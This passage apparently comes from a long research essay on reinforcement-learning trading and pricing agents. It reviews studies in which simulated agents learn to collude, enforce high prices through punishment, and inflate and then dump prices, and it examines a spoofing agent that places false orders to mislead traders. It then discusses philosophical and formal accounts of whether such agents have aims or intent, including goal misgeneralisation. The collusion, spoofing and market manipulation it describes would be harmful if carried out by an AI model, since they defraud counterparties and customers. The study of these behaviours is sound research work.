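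At intermediate levels of noise the profit index was lower, because neither mechanism worked well. Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and prices less informative about the asset's value. Adding competitors is a natural remedy. In the low-noise market the profit index fell once there were more than four speculators, but in the noisy market it rose as their number increased from two to nine. Dou and colleagues describe this rise as consistent with their theory, but the theory as they state it predicts a fall.

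The simulations needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between eight months and roughly 1,600 years at one period per second. A firm could do most of this training in a simulator, but its agent would then have learned to collude with simulated rivals and might not collude with real ones on an exchange.

### Planning agents that inflate a price together

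The speculators above are reactive agents. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, reports follow-up work with the same co-authors in which the agents could also plan. Their method, "coupled Q-learning", gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating how events will develop. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes planning as the core technology behind AI agents that pursue long-term objectives.

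In this market, some traders follow price movements. When the asset's value rises, the planning agents buy together and push the price above the new value, and the followers buy too. The agents then sell their holdings together, and the price falls back to the asset's value. They profit from both the rise and the fall, at the followers' expense. In the slides for the talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the result a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal". Reactive agents in the same market did not produce this pattern.

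Mizuta's program had already found a pump and dump for a single trader. The strategy is harder for several traders, because each would like to sell just before the others do. According to Goldstein, the mechanism that keeps the agents coordinated resembles a price trigger but is more complex. Goldstein's result is the closest published one to Hall's Flo, since the agents destabilise the market and profit from the instability. However, they do it by amplifying real news, and the researchers supplied the followers whom the agents exploit. Goldstein illustrates the finding with one price path, which shows that such agents can learn this strategy but not how often they would.

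Goldstein also argues that experiments on algorithms are unusually credible, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory and so will not behave differently there. This answers a common objection to experiments on people, but it doesn't show whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

### Is the collusion genuine?

Critics of this research mostly accept that simulated prices are high, but argue that this is because the agents have not finished learning, not because they have learned to collude.

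Asker, Fershtman and Pakes made this case in 2022 by changing how the agents update their tables. Ordinary Q-learning corrects only the estimate for the action taken. An agent that understood demand could also calculate what every other price would have earned in that period and correct all the estimates. Agents that did this learned much faster, and their prices typically fell to the competitive level. In the two-price example, the agents stop undercutting only because the estimate for the high price has stayed at 584 while the others have changed. If the agents corrected that estimate in every period, they might no longer learn to collude.

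*Collusion by mistake*, published by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in 2024, attributed the high prices to insufficient exploration. Agents that explored more thoroughly competed harder, and more sophisticated algorithms could exploit the seemingly collusive ones. In the same year, Epivent and Lambin questioned the deviation test, arguing that prices can fall after a forced cut without the agents having learned to punish it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued that if a rival's Q-learning agent can be exploited, a rational firm would choose software that exploits it, so two firms would be unlikely to keep using algorithms that left both open to exploitation.

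The noisy trading market gives some support to that last argument. When one speculator's learning rate was high, the other could gain considerably from a lower one. Dou and colleagues reply that a firm which upgraded would push its rivals to upgrade too, until nobody earned much. They also found that when agents learned their own learning rates, they could settle together on high ones. But a real firm can upgrade whenever it likes, and has no obvious reason to wait for an algorithm to decide.

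Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether punishment depends on slow, primitive learning. Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and another learns which price to charge. Each update changes the estimates for similar prices too, so the agents need much less experience. Frick's agents had 50,000 periods, which is just under six years if prices change hourly. A million periods would be more than a century.

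Across 100 simulations, the profit index averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Frick then forced each agent to make the price change that would earn it the most in a single period. In 36% of these tests, the change was unprofitable. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one period, and the two agents then returned to the earlier price by repeatedly matching each other's slightly higher prices. Agents can therefore learn to punish without the one-entry-at-a-time updating that Asker and colleagues criticised.

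The 36% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. An agent that already charges the competitive price has little to gain by changing it, so it can pass this test even if its rival never punishes anything. The pattern of responses at high prices is stronger evidence. Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods. Those agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so the highest profits came from agents that had not learned to collude in the strict sense.

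Tran and Yu (October 2026) made the deviation test more precise. They copied a running market and forced one agent to cheat in the copy, keeping every later random draw the same. Any difference between the two markets came from the cheating, apart from small irregularities in how the software ran. They counted a cartel as enforced only if cheating was unprofitable and the rival responded more strongly than a non-punishing rival would.

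By this standard, Q-learning agents enforced collusion when they set prices but not in the trading market, even though they traded almost as cautiously as a cartel. When one trading agent was forced to deviate, its rival did not react, and the deviating agent gained 23% of the profit from one competitive period. Agents trained only on current profit, which the threat of future punishment could not deter, traded even more cautiously. The excess caution disappeared when Tran and Yu let the agents update their estimates for orders they had not placed, as Asker and colleagues had done for prices. At low noise, the rival did react to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

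That low-noise result conflicts less than it appears to with the work of Dou and colleagues, who found effective punishment in the same conditions. The market Tran and Yu describe contains only informed traders, noise traders and a market maker. For a market without contrarian investors, Dou and colleagues' theory predicts over-pruning and no workable price trigger, which is close to what Tran and Yu found. However, the evidence that learning traders can punish each other effectively still comes from one team's simulations.

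Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and they learned to keep prices high because the rival would copy any cut. Others trained against a rival that frequently undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when a model that had trained against the copying rival cut its price by 10%, the other model did not respond, and the cut was profitable. Models that had trained against the undercutting rival matched a 10% cut in full, which made it unprofitable. However, only four of the nine training runs produced a pair that enforced high prices in this way, and even in those pairs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

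Simulated agents can thus enforce high prices when they can see each other's prices, but the critics are right that they often earn high profits without such enforcement. A punishment strategy that arises from incomplete learning is also not necessarily a mistake. In the two-price example, the agents reach the high price because of an outdated estimate, but each then correctly estimates that undercutting would cost it money. Tran and Yu's language models likewise learned to match price cuts as a defence against a cheat, and this happened to enforce a cartel when they competed with copies of themselves.

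### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effect on margins in a 2023 paper. When nearby competitors had both adopted the software, their average margins rose by almost a third, according to Frick's summary. When only one station had adopted it, its margin did not change significantly. If the software had raised profits only by forecasting demand better, a lone adopter should have benefited too. The increase also grew gradually over a couple of years, as one might expect if the algorithms had to learn.

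Assad and colleagues could not observe the software directly, so they inferred when each station had adopted it from sudden changes in how the station set prices. They also couldn't make a station cut its price to see how its rival responded, so they could not tell whether the programs punished price cuts or had both failed to try lower prices. Human sellers may also have caused the slow rise, since earlier research on petrol retailers found that people took about as long to coordinate, while Q-learning agents with hourly prices would need far longer. The evidence makes it fairly likely that pricing software weakened competition in this market, but gives little indication of whether the programs had learned to punish each other.

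### What the mechanism reveals about aim

In the low-noise trading market, a speculator responds to what its rival seems to have done in a way that makes cheating unprofitable. The response also depends on later rewards, because punishing a rival with aggressive trading loses the agent money at the time. Both facts suggest that the high profits are connected to what the agent's policy is organised to achieve. In the noisy market, a speculator keeps trading the same way while its rival takes part of its profit, so it does nothing to protect the high profits. It would trade more aggressively if it had better estimates. It would be misleading to say that this agent aims to restrain competition, although its customers and counterparties may lose just as much.

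Punishment alone still does not prove that an agent has an aim. A price-trigger agent observes only the price, so it responds to a random noise trade in the same way as to a cheating rival. Tran and Yu's models matched any price cut, and most of those tested also copied an irrelevant price that the researchers had inserted into their instructions. A simple rule that makes no reference to cartels, such as "charge what the other firm charged last time", can sustain one. A more informative test would be to block the agent's usual response, or make it ineffective, and see whether the agent finds another way to restore the high price.

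## Whether a trained agent has aims at all

One way to test whether an agent has an aim is to block its usual response and see whether it finds another way to the same result. This test is based on one particular definition of an aim. Other definitions call for other tests, and the definitions differ even on whether a thermostat has aims.

### Four accounts of an aim

One account of purpose, given in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), ties it to the correction of errors. The paper grew out of a failed wartime project. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. On the paper's account, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it uses signals from the target to measure how far off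 course it is, and steers to reduce the error. A clock is not purposeful, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards a final state. Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it reacts to.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead started from an observer who takes what he called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given both. People do this when they play against a chess program, because knowing its code would hardly help them during a game. For Dennett, a system has goals if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and does better than a description of how it works. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea into a measure, which Rajcic and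 Søgaard (2025) restate in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A decision is goal-directed towards some score to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it maximises that score. A mouse that wanders a maze at random gets the lowest value for goal-directedness towards the cheese, and one that always takes the single best route to it gets the highest.

Fred Dretske's account requires learning. In the summary that Butlin (2022) gives in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, an output counts as an action only if three conditions hold:

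- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

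Donald Davidson set a higher standard. On his account, a trader places a large order for a reason if she wants a better price, believes the order will bring it about, and places it because of that desire and belief. He also thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, since having a belief involves understanding that it could be false. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a minimal version for AI systems. The action must be grounded in beliefs and desires, cohere with a model of the world, and have causes that an observer can trace.

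| Account | Thermostat | Reactive Q-learner | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Has an aim: it acts on the gap between the temperature and the setting | Unclear: it corrects its predictions of reward | Has an aim if it checks results and replans |
| Intentional stance | Barely: a description of the switch predicts it just as well | Has an aim while the market resembles the training market | Has an aim, including after changes that its model reflects |
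| Learned indicators (Dretske) | No aim: it has learned nothing | Has an aim | Has an aim if it learned its model, but not if a programmer supplied everything |
| Beliefs and desires (Davidson) | No aim | Doubtful: it has preferences of a sort, but no belief about effects | Close, but fails the language requirement |

The Q-learner is an unclear case on the feedback account because its learning rule corrects an unusual kind of error, the difference between the reward the agent expected and the reward it received. An agent that expects £20 from spoofing and receives £20 makes no correction, even if another strategy would earn £100. It has no target profit equivalent to a thermostat's setting. Byrd's spoofing agent had something closer to one, since it observed whether it could sell at a target profit and could keep renewing its orders until that was possible.

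Dretske's learning requirement is also open to question. Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection between a state and an output. Butlin replies that without the requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. This is a reason to want the requirement, but it doesn't explain why learning makes the difference.

### The sceptical argument

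People who doubt that a simple learning agent could aim at harm usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. An agent aims at an outcome only if it represents that outcome.
2. A table of action values does not represent any outcome.
3. So a reactive agent that consists of such a table, and has learned to spoof, does not aim to mislead anybody.

The first premise helps separate aims from accidents. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but nobody would say it aims to stop the water. Anyone who rejects the premise has to say what the rock lacks, if not representation. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) supports an even stronger requirement, since it treats the ability to model the consequences of one's actions as the essential property of an agent.

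Butlin answers that the rock lacks the right kind of history. He compares AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a deep Q-network that learns to play Atari games. AlexNet learned to label pictures from correctly labelled examples. It meets Dretske's three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The Q-network's moves change what appears on the screen, and it can learn to choose a move that brings no immediate reward because of what the move makes available later, as with a false order before a sale. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it learns to select its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of usefulness.

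This definition does not require the agent to represent the outcome. Butlin gives the example of Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation. The method does not record which situation an action led to, but the consequences still shape the policy because they determine the totals. On this view, an agent can place a false order for the sake of a better sale without representing the sale, provided that learning preserved the habit because better sales followed.

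On Butlin's account, whether a spoofing program has an aim can depend on how its programmer divided the manoeuvre into steps, which seems strange. Butlin says that programs for "bandit" problems, in which the task is to find the most rewarding of several options, are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The invented spoofing program that treated the whole manoeuvre as one action was solving a bandit problem. If the programmer splits the manoeuvre into a false order and a later sale, the program has to learn that the order leads to a better position for selling, so it counts as an agent. Yet both programs could send identical orders to the exchange. Byrd's agent is a less troublesome case because it placed, renewed and cancelled its orders in separate steps.

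Butlin attributes to these systems only the goal of greater reward over a period of interaction, and he says explicitly that this differs from a person having a goal in mind. One can therefore accept that the spoofing agent has a goal and still accept the sceptic's conclusion, because the agent's goal is to profit, not to deceive other traders.

The second premise is too strong, because an entry of 20 in the table represents something about the future, an expected gain of £20. But the table doesn't represent how the order leads to the gain. Q-learning uses the new situation to calculate its correction and then discards that situation, so the finished table records that the order is worth placing but not that it raises bids. The sceptic needs only the weaker premise that the table represents no outcome except reward.

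Even the weaker premise holds only for agents that store what they learn in a table. Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found plans inside a neural network that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, although its designers had given it no model of the game. When they altered the internal states that encoded a plan, the network's moves changed to match. Many of the trading agents in the experiments use neural networks, including those that learned to manipulate a benchmark. Labelling the learning method "reactive" therefore cannot establish that a trained network represents no outcomes, which requires examining the network's internal states.

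The word "mislead" causes a further difficulty, because in the strict sense an agent can aim to mislead people only if it represents their beliefs. A planning agent could predict that a large buy order will raise bids and still not represent what any trader believes. If the sceptical argument shows that the reactive agent does not aim to mislead, it shows the same of this planning agent, which predicts the whole sequence and chooses the order because of it. The argument therefore shows less than it seems to if the question is whether the agent aimed to move the price with an order that it would cancel.

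### What training selects for and what the agent pursues

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent does not necessarily seek the reward it is trained on. A spoofing agent rewarded for profit, for example, may not be seeking profit. The training procedure uses reward as a signal to change the policy. Reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to it, and these need not include any representation of reward, let alone a desire for it.

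Experiments from the same year showed that what an agent learns to pursue can differ from what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so it had not lost its skills. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. They had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful they collected more than they could use. Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner around a course. It kept following when the partner visited the points on the course in the wrong order, although this reduced its reward. Researchers call this pattern goal misgeneralisation.

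The experiments on market manipulation leave the same gap. While Byrd's agent was learning, larger profits came with a particular pattern of orders and with other traders' mistaken responses to it. The reward alone can't show which of these the policy would follow if they stopped occurring together. An agent might have learned a habit of keeping large buy orders in the book, which it would continue at a loss in a market where nobody reacted. The gap is narrower for an agent that keeps a table of estimated future rewards and picks the action with the highest estimate. But those estimates can be wrong. The spoofing agent avoided its most profitable action because its estimate for that action was −5.5.

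More recent work has tried to measure how far an agent pursues a given goal. Because an agent can also fail through lack of ability, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures ability separately. It estimates how well a language model performs the component skills of a task, such as measuring blocks, and then how well the model could do on the full task if it used those skills fully. The score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves. If random stacking would produce a 10 cm tower and the model's skills would allow 30 cm, a 25 cm tower gains 15 of the possible 20 cm and scores 0.75. A model with weak skills can still score 1 if it does the best it can. A score below 0 means that the model did worse than chance, which in a capable model would suggest that it was working against the task.

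Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined the model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate mazes written as text. It performed worse in larger and more obstructed mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

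The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still collected the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of trials. It reached the goal in 71% of trials, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. This behaviour resembles that of the agents that collected too many keys, except that here the goal came from written instructions. Perhaps the model treated the key as worth having because keys matter so often in the games and stories that language models learn from.

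Arghal and colleagues trained separate small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the agent and the goal, along with several of the agent's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. If a similar probe on a spoofing agent recovered the bids that would follow a false order, the sceptic's second premise would fail for that agent. But a successful probe does not prove that the agent uses the information, so a researcher would also have to alter the internal state and check whether the orders changed.

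Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, for example, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals predict the same route. "Profit", "higher bids" and "misled traders" are equally hard to separate in a market where they always occur together. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

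They add that the usual models assume a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a serious problem for studying collusion, which depends on how the other agent behaves. The forced deviations in the collusion experiments partly avoid this problem. Experimenters also don't need to decide between all possible descriptions of a goal. To compare "higher bids" with "profit", they need only train an agent in a market where false orders still raise bids but the agent can sell only at a price fixed in advance, and see whether it still learns to place false orders.

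### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

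0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left instead. A mouse that has had the chance to learn this goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it slips three times in four, because slipping will then usually carry it to the right. A mouse that adjusts to both changes is choosing its direction because of where the direction leads.

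The method can also distinguish a goal from a step towards it. The experimenter changes how the mouse's choice affects its position, but also arranges that position no longer affects whether the mouse gets cheese. The mouse would still adapt if it only wanted to reach a particular square, but would have no reason to if it wanted the cheese.

Mizuta's study contained an experiment of this kind. When prices stopped responding to trades, the genetic algorithm found a strategy of buying cheap shares instead of a pump and dump. The search therefore passes the test, but the list of instructions it produced does not, because the list was fixed and would have carried on unchanged if the market had changed while it was running.

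Most trained policies have a milder form of the same problem. Developers often stop an agent's learning before they deploy it, which "freezes" its policy. If other traders then start to ignore large orders, a frozen reactive agent keeps placing them. Kenton and colleagues accept that, in general, the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy does not. They treat thermostats the same way. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

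Butlin disagrees about frozen policies. He holds that an output is an action because of the process that produced it, and stopping the learning doesn't change that history, so a frozen spoofing agent is still an agent. Suppose a firm trains a second network to copy the frozen agent's orders, using labelled examples as in AlexNet's training. The copy would behave identically, but Butlin's account oddly implies that it is not an agent, because its own training was sensitive only to whether it matched the examples.

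Ashton and Franklin take an intermediate position in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). They compare reactive agents with fast, automatic human thinking ("System 1" in popular psychology) and argue that acting without a plan does not rule out intent. But because such an agent has no model of the world, they suggest that we can call it intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. An investigator who wanted to know the purpose of a deployed policy would need that environment, or the data from it, as well as the policy.

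Whether a system appears to have an aim also depends on which parts of it the observer considers together. Deep deterministic policy gradient, one of the methods behind the benchmark manipulation, and Frick's soft actor-critic both train a critic network that predicts rewards and an actor network that learns to choose what the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues analysed a simple system of this type. Considered alone, the critic is only trying to predict accurately and the actor is only trying to get a good rating, and neither aim involves prices. But together they adapt to whatever moves the reward, and Kenton and colleagues say that the whole system is trying to influence its surroundings "in an intuitive and practical sense". An analysis of only the actor or only the critic would find no aim to manipulate a benchmark, even in an agent that had learned to manipulate one.

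Whether the policy or the training process has the aim therefore depends on the agent. An agent that keeps learning while it trades contains both the policy and the training process. A planning agent that updates its predictions from recent prices can pass the test without any change to its planning method, and an agent built on a language model may pass if somebody tells it in writing that the market has changed. A frozen table can't adapt in any of these ways, so saying that it aims at profit is shorthand for saying that the process that made it was directed at profit. That process ends before the table reaches a real exchange, and it was directed at profit in a different market, usually a simulated one.

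### Intent as what a process optimises

The blogger Zack_M_Davis (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Intent* that intent, whatever else it may be, is the cause of optimised behaviour, so we should infer it from what a system's actions consistently achieve. How the system feels and what it says about itself do not settle whether it has intent, and the argument would apply even to an agent that represents and experiences nothing. For example, a father who threatens his son whenever calm discussion fails to get him what he wants may sincerely say that he lost control, but his outbursts differ from a mistake in arithmetic because they come when they are useful to him.

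Davis calls this algorithmic intent, to distinguish it from conscious intent. He defines deception similarly, as sending signals that were selected because they make the receivers' beliefs less accurate. Some fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond, which Davis calls deceptive even though a firefly can't plan it in words. He also imagines a company that generates advertisements automatically and keeps the one that sells best. If that advertisement makes false medical claims, he hopes a court would reject the defence that no human consciously intended to deceive.

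A spoofing agent fits this description about as well as the firefly does. Its false orders survived training because other traders misread them, and the sceptic's point about the table would not change that. But a commenter, Viliam, objected that the definition is too broad. Pale skin helps people in northern countries make vitamin D, so under this definition a pale man "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he has never heard of vitamins. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, drew on Dennett's intentional stance to reply that we should speak of algorithmic intent only where assuming a goal makes the description of the behaviour much shorter, which it does not for skin colour.

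The reply works for the individual man, whose skin would stay pale if he moved to the equator. It works less well for the species, because biologists predict skin colour from latitude by asking what would be advantageous. Anything like an aim in that case would belong to natural selection, not to the man. A frozen spoofing policy is related to its training in much the same way as the man is to natural selection. Davis's definition allows the optimisation to be attributed to the training process, the policy or the company that runs both, and includes no rule for choosing between them.

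His definition of deception also depends on what was selected for. Training kept the false orders because they were profitable, and they were profitable because traders misread them. How one distinguishes a means from a side effect determines whether training selected for the misreading or only for the profit, with the misreading as a by-product.

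## Intention: ends, means and side effects

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined an intentional action as one to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. If a woman knocks a cup off a table and explains that a noise startled her, she has given a cause but not a reason. A human spoofer could say that she placed the buy order to raise other traders' bids, that she wanted higher bids so that she could sell at a better price, and that she wanted the better price for the profit. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Intention*, notes that such a series of answers runs in the opposite order to the agent's reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means.

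Intending a result also differs from predicting it. In an example that Thompson retells, a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects his list. A pension fund manager who wrongly predicts that her sale will lower the price is like the detective, because she has only her prediction to correct. A spoofer whose false order fails to raise the price is like the shopper, and still has to change the market to get the intended result.

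The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention, and a human spoofer shows all of them. She has an intention for the future, to cancel the order later. She places the order with the intention of raising the price. She also places it intentionally, not by accident. Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), argued that philosophers had neglected intentions for the future by trying to reduce them to desires and beliefs. People make plans that settle part of what they will do later. Someone who has decided to fly on Friday buys a ticket, turns down invitations for that day, and does not reconsider the decision every morning.

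A reactive trading agent does not plan to cancel a false order when it places one. Byrd's spoofing agent looked up the best action again at every step and stored no decision to cancel later. It cancelled because cancelling had a high estimated value in the next situation.

### The two bombers

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's best-known example, in which two pilots both want to weaken an enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in a nearby school. The same number of children die in each case, but their deaths are a means for Terror Bomber and a side effect for Strategic Bomber.

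In his 1987 book, Bratman distinguished the two pilots by what they would do. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they are in class. He can't also order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children move during the raid, he changes course to follow them. Strategic Bomber does none of these things. Whether he is sorry about the deaths or indifferent to them, he has no reason to keep the children where they are.

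*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on the concept of intention in law, offers a related test, in which an action has at least partly failed if its intended effect does not occur, but its success does not depend on whether a side effect occurs. Strategic Bomber's raid can still be a complete success if the children survive.

Philosophers often use the two pilots to defend the principle of double effect, which holds that an agent may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. Bratman was more interested in the psychology, and The Information Philosopher quotes his warning that one can accept the distinction without giving it so much moral weight. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story leaves out details that could explain why people judge the pilots differently, such as whether their wars differ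 in some other respect or one pilot is crueller. Simulated markets avoid part of this problem, because a researcher can run two agents in the same market and change only their rewards.

### Intention as a counterfactual

An agent that consists of a table of estimated rewards cannot be asked why it acted. To judge whether it intended a result, computer scientists therefore ask what it would have done if that result had been certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

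Ward and colleagues represent such cases in causal diagrams, where an arrow means that one thing affects another. The diagram ends in the agent's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the agent:

- fire → insurance payment → Bob's utility
- fire → destruction of Alice's car

An agent can intend a result only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that result, to its utility. No arrow runs from the car to Bob's utility.

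This approach builds on the work of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. On their definition, an agent that performs action a intends to affect a set of results Y if

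EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with Y as a would have made it),

and if no smaller part of Y would satisfy the condition. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over the alternative actions a′. In words, once the agent has Y for certain, some other action is at least as good as a.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have more than one reason for an action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he would gain 50 units of utility from Rufus's death and 50 from Sibella's. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

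Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then added a second step, which identifies the particular outcome an agent intends, given the things it intends to affect. The agent must consider the outcome possible, and no other possible outcome may be better for it. Ward and colleagues show that this step gives the wrong result when the best outcome depends on luck. In their example, a video recommender is rewarded when the user watches, and it earns its highest reward when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep, but under the 2018 definition it intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that was its reason for choosing the video.

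The same fault would appear in the spoofing example if unrelated good news occasionally lifted the price to £10.20. The agent would count as intending £10.20, which it cannot influence, and not the £10.05 that its false orders produce. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed something similar, remarking that a person who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize and that it would be strange to say she intends to.

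Ward and colleagues correct the fault by tying each intended result to particular settings, where a setting is one complete way that the chance events could turn out. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes the results Y in the settings W if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it],

and if no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The left side is the expected utility of the agent's own policy. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative, except that in the settings W the results Y come out as they would have under the agent's own policy. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only those results that its decision causes according to its own model of the world, which rules out the lucky £10.20. And because the agent chooses a whole policy, the choice covers later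 steps such as cancelling an order. This is their substitute for the commitment that Bratman found in plans.

### The test on the spoofing agent

In the invented example, honest selling gains £0, while a false order earns £50 with probability 0.8 and loses £100 with probability 0.2, when somebody fills it. The diagram has three branches:

- false order → higher price → profit
- false order → unwanted fill → profit
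- higher price → buyers overpay

To test whether the agent intended a result, we suppose that, in the cases where spoofing would have caused it, the result would happen whatever the agent did.

| Result guaranteed | Honest selling earns | Spoofing earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £20 |
| Higher price | 0.8 × £50 = £40 | £20 |
| Unwanted fill | 0.2 × −£100 = −£20 | £20 |

If the higher price were guaranteed, selling honestly would be better than spoofing, so the agent spoofed in order to raise the price. If the fill were guaranteed, spoofing would still be better, so the fill was not a reason for spoofing, although the agent may have known the exact risk of a fill. A path to profit in the diagram is necessary for intention but not sufficient, since the fill also has such a path.

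The set of settings W must be as small as possible. If we divide the successful cases into many equally likely ones, W contains only half of them, because guaranteeing the price rise in that half would already make honest selling match spoofing (0.4 × £50 = £20). Any half will do, so every successful case belongs to some set that meets the definition, and the agent intentionally caused the price rise in all of them. In the cases where the order fills, the price does not rise, so the agent did not cause a rise. It still chose its policy for the sake of one, since it did not know in advance which case it would face.

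### Reading intention from behaviour

The example supplied the probabilities and utilities needed for the calculation, but an investigator studying a real agent might have neither. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, based on behaviour. An agent behaviourally intends a result if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that result. As before, the definition requires that no smaller set of results or settings is enough to produce the change.

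The two definitions provably agree under three conditions. The agent must maximise its expected utility after every possible change to its environment. It must follow its policy instead of the alternative only when the policy yields strictly more utility, so that a switch between equally good options does not affect the result. The observer's diagram of the situation must also match the agent's own model.

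A spoofing agent that is still learning roughly meets these conditions. If a researcher raised the sale price in 80% of rounds regardless of the agent's action, its estimate for honest selling would tend towards £40, and it would mostly stop spoofing. If she instead charged it £100 in 20% of rounds regardless of its action, it would keep spoofing. But this agent also returns to honest selling for a while after two filled orders in a row, so a single change of behaviour would prove little, and she would have to repeat the experiment many times. A frozen agent would place the same orders after either intervention, so it would not behaviourally intend anything.

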